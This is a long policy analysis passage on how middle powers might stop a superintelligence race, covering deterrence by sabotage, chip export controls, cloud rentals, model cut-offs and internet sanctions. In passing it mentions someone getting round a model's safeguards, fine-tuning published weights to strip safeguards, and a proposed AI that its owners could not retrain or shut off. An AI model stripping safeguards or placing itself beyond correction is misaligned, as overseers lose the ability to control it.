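China might be more likely than the United States to join first. It is behind in the race, so it would lose less from a halt, and Rendall and colleagues do not think it is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. If China joined the EU and India, the coalition would account for about 38 percent of world output, or just over half of the economy outside the United States. But China would have to open its data centres to inspection while its main rival kept building, and it would want some assurance that the United States would soon follow.

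### When a superpower would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a reason to expect that it might. They argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back and races only because it does not trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. They start from the assumptions of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If those assumptions hold, a race could provoke a great-power war as well as end in loss of control.

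Suppose a superpower values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 3 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back gives it 10q on average and racing gives it 8q + 3(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above 0.6. If the coalition imposes a penalty of 2 on any state that races, racing gives 6q + 1(1 − q), and holding back is better once q is above 0.2. Moderate penalties can make a large difference to a government that would like to stop but does not trust its rival.

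They make no difference to a government that prefers winning to a joint halt. If winning alone were worth 15 instead of 8, racing would still be the better choice at any level of trust, even with the penalty of 2. President Trump may see the race this way. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Amadori and colleagues accept much of this. They write that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation may not stop it, so they want the agreement early and include self-defence. One of them has argued that harsh economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' programmes, giving middle powers time to build a military deterrent with a good chance of working. This seems optimistic. France and India have nuclear weapons, but either would risk its own destruction by attacking American or Chinese data centres.

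### Retaliation against one member at a time

The United States or China could concentrate its pressure on one member of the coalition. Suppose the United States can impose losses of 30 on a coalition of ten. If it spreads them evenly, each member loses 3. If it puts all 30 on one member, that member has a strong reason to leave unless the other nine each pay it 3 to even out the losses. A promise of compensation would make singling out a member less useful, but the nine would have to keep paying for as long as the pressure lasted.

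Money also cannot replace everything a superpower can withdraw. Most EU countries, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. A threat to withdraw that protection, like the one South Korea faced in the 1970s, might make a member leave the coalition faster than any tariff would. India is less exposed because it has no American security guarantee.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the paper honest about what it would take to constrain the United States from outside, and concludes from it that the attempt is hopeless. In his view, the plan gives countries no way to back out, greatly rewards any member that defects, and asks overstretched governments to threaten an ally's digital infrastructure. He adds that the proposal could do damage even if never adopted, because Americans would see AI safety as a foreign attempt to regulate their economy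 without their consent.

A co-author of the proposal has conceded that its first version did not deal with pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties could keep members in, but would also make governments more reluctant to join. He also says the coalition needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to end its country's independence, even in the best case, would be hard to buy off. The plan therefore depends on persuading leaders first, and their successors may not be convinced.

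### Deterrence without a treaty

Another proposal requires no signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that powerful states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. Each superpower would hold back because it expected this sabotage, a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

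The threatened actions escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. MAIM is mainly meant to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM would stop a project while it was still under way, so it would work even if the victim never found out who was responsible.

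In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If the sabotage succeeds, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. The estimates are personal judgements, but they help locate disagreements. For example, someone who thought China would never strike American soil could lower the second number and keep the others.

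Rendall and colleagues doubt that second claim. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", although leaders risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They think a strike would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a distinct event, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, so the leader could advance in small steps that never quite justify an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, adds that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a state loses the same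 thing whether it stops its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, citing American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that early acts of sabotage would show a rival where the line was. In their view, a rival that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They attribute most of the danger to the race itself, since frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy.

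The reply to Rehman is partly persuasive, because a delayed project is better for a rival than an undisturbed one. The claim that MAIM adds no danger of its own is less convincing. Deterrence requires data centres to stay vulnerable, and Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the strictest cybersecurity for them. Weak security would also make models easier to steal. But if strong security stopped cyberattacks and covert sabotage from working, only missiles would be left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

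The country in the lead could lower the risk of attack by restraining itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) recommends this to the United States on grounds of self-interest alone, because a preventive war with a nearly equal power would probably harm the United States more than its lead would benefit it.

MAIM avoids the opt-in problem, since a state can sabotage a project whose owner has agreed to nothing. But most middle powers could do little except watch, and a war between the superpowers would harm them too. The agreement proposed by Amadori and colleagues is partly meant to give these countries their own deterrent, with published red lines and economic penalties before any use of force. Hendrycks and Khoja also see agreements as the later stage of deterrence, because they think rivals would accept inspections once each knew that the other could disrupt its work.

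### Bargaining for access and protection

Other advisers tell middle powers to stop trying to control AI development and to secure the best place they can in a world that the United States and China dominate. The research organisation Forethought published one such plan, aimed mainly at Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Under the plan, these middle powers would support the United States against China and demand access to the best American models in return. To give that demand weight, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused.

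Forethought expects this leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. It therefore suggests that allies later demand switches that could disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. It also suggests that they press for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. This would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the system or turn it off. Forethought admits that Americans might find such a permanent transfer of power to AI insane.

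This plan and the coalition use the same leverage in opposite ways. A country cannot both withhold chips from the United States to stop its AI programme and supply them in exchange for what the programme produces. The choice depends largely on which danger a government fears more. Access to American models would help against poverty or military weakness, but it would not protect an ally if the United States lost control of its AI.

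Leverage can also weaken once a country uses it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Liu recommends small groups in which each country contributes a different part of the AI supply chain, so that every member needs the others. Such groups might be easier to hold together than a coalition against a superpower, but they are meant to gain influence and secure supply, and they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

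Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country shapes, develops and uses AI in its own interest. These strategies can include a close alliance. The United Arab Emirates gave up on full independence in AI and used its money and energy to win access to advanced American models and large data centres. Chatham House considers this an alliance made from a position of strength, but few other countries have as much to offer.

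Middle powers could also build advanced AI together. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the dilemma that makes this attractive: adopting American or Chinese systems makes a country dependent on them, but avoiding them risks leaving it behind economically and militarily. A joint project might solve both problems, but if it succeeded, it would add another competitor to the race that Amadori and colleagues want to stop.

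Leicht thinks middle powers should prepare for AI they cannot control. He expects criminals to target their citizens early, and recommends investing in defences against misuse. He also warns that if AI replaced many workers, their wages would in effect flow to American companies that foreign governments could not easily tax. He grants that countries with important parts of the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". They might still use it if they became desperate enough, and he sees this as a danger to prevent.

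A country can prepare for AI and still join a coalition later, but an exclusive alliance may prevent it from joining. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power could offer a country access to its AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity, on terms that shut out the great power's rival. A country that accepted such terms would find it much harder to join trade restrictions against its AI supplier.

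## Denying outside states chips, cloud computing and models

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the only large test of denial against a capable state. It can show whether denial slows AI development, but not whether denial can persuade a state to join an agreement, because the United States has never offered China the chips in return for limits on training.

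### Where AI chips come from

Making an AI chip requires companies in several countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes chips designed by Nvidia and other companies, printing patterns of tiny components, layer by layer, on discs of silicon. For the finest layers, it needs machines from the Dutch company ASML that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Other essential equipment comes from American companies and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, supplied mainly by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

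Losing any of these inputs can stop production, so each of these few governments could seriously damage an outside state's chip supply. Almost no other government has anything comparable to withhold. The United States has the widest reach because it claims legal authority over many foreign chips made with American tools or software. TSMC complies because it could hardly run its factories without American equipment.

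Suppliers keep some leverage after a sale because chip-making machines need maintenance and spare parts, but withholding these costs them revenue. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A coalition denying chips to an outside state would need the governments of the few supplier countries to keep accepting such losses.

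### The American controls in practice

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, left the computing speed almost unchanged and kept selling. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these modified chips. The department extended the rule to them a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China. The Trump administration blocked the weaker chip in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in January 2026 began to consider licences for the more powerful H200. It still barred sales of Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer.

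Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China, though it earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. China's own policy may be part of the reason. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes Beijing's response to the H200 as lukewarm and says Beijing has required Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips.

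Congress is trying to make the controls stricter and harder for a president to relax. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The second, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks. The third would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, and give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

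China's own chips remain well behind. Feith (2026), who supports the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. China's chipmakers have no extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. However, Feith's comparison doesn't show how many chips China can make, and a country with plenty of electricity can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them.

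Smuggling narrows the gap, but nobody knows well by how much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The low end of the MIRI team's estimate of smuggled chips was the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. That many in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Smugglers probably deliver to many separate buyers, so the chips are less useful than they would be in one place, but a government could collect them.

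### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Chinese companies can lawfully rent chips that American law forbids them to buy. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tan cites this report and adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company.

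Tan notes that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Whether they are too few depends on how much computation the new model needs. A rental that looks minor in a race between superpowers could still break a strict training limit. If each Blackwell chip sustains 1,000 trillion operations a second, INF Tech's chips would reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days and 10²⁶ in about 16 months. Tencent's would reach 10²⁶ in 77 days.

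The gap exists because the Commerce Department does not treat cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. When an American company sells chips to a data centre abroad, the department could make the export licence conditional on who rents them, but it generally has not. It has even less power over data centres in the United States, because a sale within the country is not an export.

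On 12 January 2026 the US House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access and punish violations. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It would not oblige the department to restrict anything, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version also defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Faisal reports that the ban on Blackwell sales in the December defence bill also contains language against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Renting these chips remotely remains legal until one of the two bills becomes law.

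Cloud companies would mostly be the ones enforcing a rental ban, and they would have to find out who their customers are. A customer can hide behind a shell company or divide a training run among several data centres. Tan suggests auditing customers whose use passes a set amount of computing, so that companies renting chips for video streaming or storage would not be audited. Members of an agreement could also try to block connections to an outside state, but closing an account is simpler for a cloud company.

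Renting chips to an outside state has one large advantage over selling them: members of an agreement can end access immediately if the state becomes dangerous, but they cannot retrieve chips they have sold. Rentals may also let American intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers are doing, although cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work. Tan warns that Washington can cut off access only once, because doing so would push China to rely on its own chips. A coalition might do better to keep renting for monitored, permitted uses and hold the cut-off in reserve.

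### Withdrawing a finished model

Members can also cut off an outside state's access to AI models. Most leading American models run on their developers' servers and customers never receive the weights, so the developer can stop the service within hours.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Someone had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, and officials thought this created serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable. Because the order covered every foreign national, including those at allied institutions, Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July. Chavez writes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026) that the order was the first use of export controls to take a working AI model off the market.

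An order against a single outside state could be much narrower. American sanctions can already target a single person. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. But a determined government could still use a model through a front company in a member state, just as it could rent chips through one.

Withdrawing a model also leaves the outside state with whatever it has already learned from it. Developers can train their own models on a strong model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) lists distillation among the ways China is catching up, along with smuggling, cloud access and domestic production. Members would therefore have to limit distillation while the model was still in service.

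### Published weights

No government can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each and fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips. Anyone who downloaded them can run the model without contacting DeepSeek, copy it for others and train it further, which can remove safeguards that the developer built in. Deleting the original from the internet would stop some new downloads but would not affect existing copies.

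Members could forbid their own companies to publish the weights of dangerous models, but the ban would not bind an outside state's companies. The United States has not forbidden such publication. The chip rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration scrapped, would have restricted exports of weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted published weights.

Published weights also weaken the chip controls, because an outside state can build on a model that someone else has trained. A state limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what V3 took to train, could download V3 and use all its computation for the later stage of training, in which a model practises solving problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that this stage took OpenAI's first reasoning model less than 10 percent of the computation used to train its base model, and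 that it improved the model far more per operation than further training of the base model would have. The state's model would therefore be more capable than the computation the state used would suggest.

### How long a computing advantage lasts

Suppose that outside states can afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and that a dangerous capability now needs 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 100. If better methods divide the computation needed by *a* each year, the gap closes after

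years = log(gap) / log(*a*).

With threefold progress this gives log(100)/log(3), or 4.2 years. With sixfold progress it gives 2.6.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that study covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models from different years. MIRI's article, which included the later stages of training, found rates of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model.

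| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Years until a gap of 100 closes | Years if outsiders' computing power also doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2024 study led by Ho | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low estimate | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 60 times | MIRI, high estimate | 1.1 | 1.0 |

All these rates are rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that nearly all the evidence points to fast progress, possibly tenfold a year or more, but calls the estimates "incredibly uncertain" because they rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. The fastest rates may also include the effects of distillation, which would be harder for a state without access to the leading models.

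Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had usually been too high and that recent gains in capability had come more from better methods than from greater computing power. If a capability needs only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gap is thirtyfold and closes in 3.1 years at the threefold rate or 1.9 years at the sixfold rate.

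The day after Kaplan's disclosure, a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models but not all, so the strongest may have used more compute. Kaplan thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding a good method takes many experiments besides the final training run, so an outside state with few chips may be able to copy a known method long before it could discover one.

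The calculation assumes that outside states learn each new method immediately. If members kept their methods secret for a year, the gap would take a year longer to close. At the sixfold rate, that delay would have the same effect as cutting the outsiders' computing power to a sixth. Secrecy would be hard to maintain, for the same reasons that the MIRI plan's research ban is hard to verify, but it could delay outside states more than another round of chip controls.

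It also assumes that methods keep improving at a steady rate, which the members' conduct can affect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in methods as depending on investment in computing power. If so, a coalition that stopped its own frontier research would slow the progress that lets outsiders catch up. A country that denied chips to its rival while racing ahead would instead keep producing methods for the rival to copy.

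However, AI may speed up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, so that two years of progress at sixfold a year took one year, the hundredfold gap would close in 1.3 years.

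Running a model also takes chips, so an outside state that managed to train a dangerous model might be able to run only a few copies. That would limit a plan that needs large numbers of AI workers or hackers much more than it would limit one person's attempt to design a biological weapon.

### Self-sufficiency and rival blocs

Critics argue that denial pushes a country to learn to do without its suppliers. Nvidia says that selling computing power abroad ties foreign developers to American technology. China's demand that its companies use domestic chips is consistent with the critics' argument, but China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before the 2022 export controls, so the controls cannot be the only cause.

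Suppose, in the same example, that denial widens the gap from 10 to 100 but also leads the outside state to build chips faster. At the sixfold rate, a gap of 10 would close in 1.3 years if the state's computing power did not grow. If denial led the state to double its computing power every year, the gap of 100 would close in 1.9 years, so members would still gain about seven months. Denial would bring the dangerous model sooner only if the state's computing power grew more than sixfold a year, which seems unlikely for a country that has to build its own factories.

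The larger drawback of denying chips to an outside state comes later, if that state builds an independent chip industry. Members can then no longer offer it chips as a reward for joining or threaten to withhold them, and that state can also supply other outsiders. Tan notes that Chinese companies now have few AI chips to spare for export, so countries that resent American conditions have no good alternative yet. If China's production grows, more of these countries could turn to China, and members of a strict agreement would face a rival bloc with its own chip supply.

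Friendly states also worry about being cut off. In June 2026 the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said one aim of its new technology plans was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez argues that each visible cut-off gives America's partners another reason to replace American technology, and that some will turn to China's. He recommends that Washington commit to cutting off a trusted partner only on narrow grounds, to give notice in ordinary cases, and to maintain service for systems such as hospitals.

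China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Tan, China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defence industry depends. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. The United States had used its controls to secure minerals and got no limits on Chinese AI.

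Defenders of the controls can answer that a few years' delay is valuable even if the outsider eventually catches up. For an AI agreement, the value of a delay depends on how members use the time. They could use a delay of 2.6 to 4.2 years to bring in more states, work on alignment, or develop secure monitoring hardware, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take about that long. If they did none of this, they would face the same outsider later with less leverage over it.

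A coalition could weaken the case for self-sufficiency by offering chips to any state that accepted inspections. The United States has made a similar bargain with the United Arab Emirates, promising it continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. Chavez reports that officials called the promise "ironclad", though no law guarantees it. China has more reason than the Emirates to doubt such a promise, and it already has a chip industry to fall back on.

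## Cutting an outside state's internet connections

A state that cannot buy AI chips can still use the internet to reach computers, models and customers abroad. Members of an AI agreement could try to prevent this by cutting the state's connections, but they could not do so from a single point. The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately owned networks whose operators agree to carry one another's data. A country's links to it usually belong to many companies and associations, and few of the important ones take orders from a foreign government.

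### How a country connects

Suppose a student in Nairobi opens a website on a server in Frankfurt. Her computer needs the server's IP address, the number that identifies it on the network. The computer looks this up in the domain name system, a directory arranged in levels. Root servers hold the list of top-level domains such as .de, the operator of .de lists the names beneath it, and the website's own entry gives the address. Her computer then splits the request into small packets and sends them to her internet provider, which passes them to a larger carrier. The carrier takes them to Europe by undersea cable and hands them to the network that runs the server.

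Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcements on, so packets can cross the internet without anyone planning the whole path. If a cable breaks, new announcements replace the old ones and packets take another path if there is one.

About 550 undersea cables carry nearly all traffic between continents, according to Opderbeck's *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* (2026). Groups of telecommunications companies built most of the older ones, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta increasingly build their own. A cable from North America to Europe or Asia costs about $250 million. Each cable comes ashore at a landing station, where the coastal state can set conditions for its use.

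The largest carriers reach the whole internet without paying other networks to carry their traffic. Smaller networks buy this service, called transit, from bigger ones. Networks also swap traffic directly at exchange points. In Europe, exchange points are mostly non-profit associations, but some governments make all providers route traffic through state-controlled exchanges, which makes a national shutdown easier.

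Two kinds of organisation keep the records that networks rely on, but carry no traffic themselves. Five regional registries hand out IP addresses, including RIPE NCC in Amsterdam, which covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the top level of the domain name system. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022), a statement by internet engineers, officials and politicians, examined what tampering with these records would do, and the last three rows of the table draw on it.

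| Part | Who controls it | Effect of cutting it | Way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables | Carriers, large technology companies, coastal states at the landing station | Less capacity, or isolation if every link goes | Other cables, a neighbour's network, satellites |
| Transit | Private carriers | Customers lose the paths they bought | Another carrier |
| Exchange points | Associations, companies, some governments | Longer and costlier paths | Transit or a direct link |
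| IP addresses | Regional registries | Little at first, since the holder can keep using them | None needed |
| Routing security records | Regional registries | Networks that check the records drop the traffic | Networks that do not check |
| Top-level domain | ICANN and the domain's operator | Websites and email under that domain become hard to reach from anywhere | A rival root directory |

The routing records look like the most promising target. They show which network may announce which addresses, and many large carriers reject announcements that conflict with them. A registry could alter the entry for one military network, and those carriers would stop exchanging traffic with it while its civilian neighbours stayed online. But the records exist to prevent criminals from hijacking addresses. If registries used them for punishment, operators might stop relying on them, and hijacking would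 become easier everywhere. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* calls this risk unacceptable.

Countries differ greatly in how many international internet links they have. In 2011 a woman digging for scrap metal in Georgia reportedly cut a cable and left most of Armenia offline for hours. *Scenario 24*, a legal study from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, cites the outage as an example of a country's internet access depending on equipment abroad. Russia is much harder to isolate because it has fourteen land neighbours and many foreign carriers.

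### Ukraine's request and Russia's carriers

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su (Fedorov, 2022). He also wanted ICANN to help cancel the certificates that let browsers confirm that sites under those domains are genuine, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the IP addresses of all its Russian members. He argued that propaganda websites had made the invasion possible and that Russian cyberattacks were stopping Ukrainians from communicating.

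ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*. ICANN changes a country's domain at the request of authorised parties in that country, and he thought acting on another country's request would permanently damage trust in the system. ICANN also lacked the power to do some of what Ukraine asked, because independent operators run the root servers and other organisations issue the certificates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off from the domain space*.

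RIPE NCC's board had already resolved that war should not affect "the means to communicate". Ukraine's request arrived a day after the resolution was published, according to the timeline Kaufmann (2022) gave members in *RIPE NCC Services in Wartime*. The registry answered that it had no mandate to withdraw addresses unilaterally and that nobody should use registrations to enforce political outcomes (Digital Watch, *RIPE NCC responds to Ukrainian request*).

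These were partly arguments about who should decide. Internet Governance Project's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) pointed out that Ukraine had written to two executives as if they could remove a country by themselves, and that if they could, the process through which governments, companies and users agree on ICANN's rules would be meaningless. Others thought the refusals needed a better justification. In the mailing-list discussion *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*, Niels ten Oever (2022) called the registry's claim of neutrality underdeveloped and "frankly underwhelming".

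The requested measures would also have harmed civilians rather than the military. Military networks are unlikely to depend on domain name servers that foreigners control, so removing .ru would mostly have cut off Russian-speaking civilians. Cancelling certificates would have exposed bank customers to fraud until the banks obtained new ones. Shutting down the root servers in Russia would have achieved nothing, because the root directory is public and anyone can run a copy.

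Private carriers did more than the registries. In March 2022, the large American carriers Cogent and Lumen stopped serving Russian customers, and the London Internet Exchange suspended the Russian operators Rostelecom and MegaFon. Cogent said it did not want its network to carry Russian cyberattacks. But the big Russian operators also bought transit from other foreign carriers, so their traffic shifted to those networks and the country stayed online. A carrier that leaves loses its customers to those that remain, so each has a reason to stay.

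The European Union ordered internet providers to block the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, a narrower measure than cutting off a country. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found that traffic to the sanctioned outlets fell measurably, but concluded that a complete or nearly complete block would need closer coordination. Providers in different member states applied the ban differently. A coalition of dozens of states would probably struggle to isolate a whole country, since the EU could not fully block a few websites within its own territory.

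### A blocklist for sanctions

*Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, published on 10 March, was a response to Ukraine's letter. Its signatories included three members of the European Parliament, the founding president of ICANN and Bill Woodcock, head of Packet Clearing House, which supports exchange points around the world. They agreed that cutting off a whole population is disproportionate, partly because it leaves people with only their own government's information. They said sanctions should instead be precise and have a stated goal against which people can judge them, and that military and propaganda agencies could be legitimate targets.

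They proposed a small body that would decide by consensus which addresses and domain names to sanction, then publish the list as data feeds. Network operators could choose to subscribe, and their equipment would then automatically drop traffic to the listed addresses and stop looking up the listed names. Operators already use such feeds against spam and malware, so they would need no new technology. In *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, Woodcock (2022) told network operators that he expected the list to be empty 99 percent of the time.

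Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, objected that operators would be setting themselves up as "legislature, police, judge, and jury". He worried about the precedent, about concentrating such authority, and about whom they would censor next. Woodcock replied that operators already make such judgements every day about spam and fraud, using dozens of competing lists that nobody has to follow. Bush wrote that he would probably close his own small services to Russian users.

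Woodcock's answer addresses the worry about centralisation better than the worry about authority. Nearly everyone agrees on what spam is, but people disagree about which broadcasters are propaganda organs, and they would disagree at least as much about which laboratories are building a forbidden AI.

By August 2022 the idea had moved away from having the internet community choose the targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON: How Sanctions Impact Internet Operators* describes the resulting Internet Sanctions Project, which helps operators apply sanctions that governments have already imposed. Governments name a company or a person, and operators need to know which addresses and domains belong to them. This version would be more useful for an AI agreement, because the members could decide whom to sanction under their own rules and operators could use the project's lists to see what to block.

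### Missing the target

In late August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 IP addresses in order to stop access to 14 websites that copyright holders accused of infringement. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for many customers. Thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable in Austria for two days, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022).

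This happened because many websites share an IP address. Cloudflare examined about 255 million domain names and found that fewer than 10.7 million addresses were enough to reach all of them from any one region. Fewer than ten addresses served a fifth of the names. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in discouraging such blocks, but other evidence supports its finding. A Slovak non-profit that reviewed Russia's blocking system in 2017 found that 97 percent of the 6.5 million blocked sites and pages were blocked only because they shared an address with an intended target.

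An AI service that runs on a large cloud company's servers would be hard to block by IP address for the same reason. Blocking its domain name is more precise, but the service can register a new name, and users can look up the old one through a foreign directory server that ignores the block.

Targets can also evade restrictions by reorganizing. Stark Industries Solutions, a hosting company that appeared two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, became a frequent source of Russian-linked cyberattacks and fake news. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned PQ Hosting, a Moldovan company that was one of Stark's two main links to the wider internet, and PQ Hosting's two owners. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that the sanctions did little to stop Stark from rebranding and transferring its assets to other companies under the same control.

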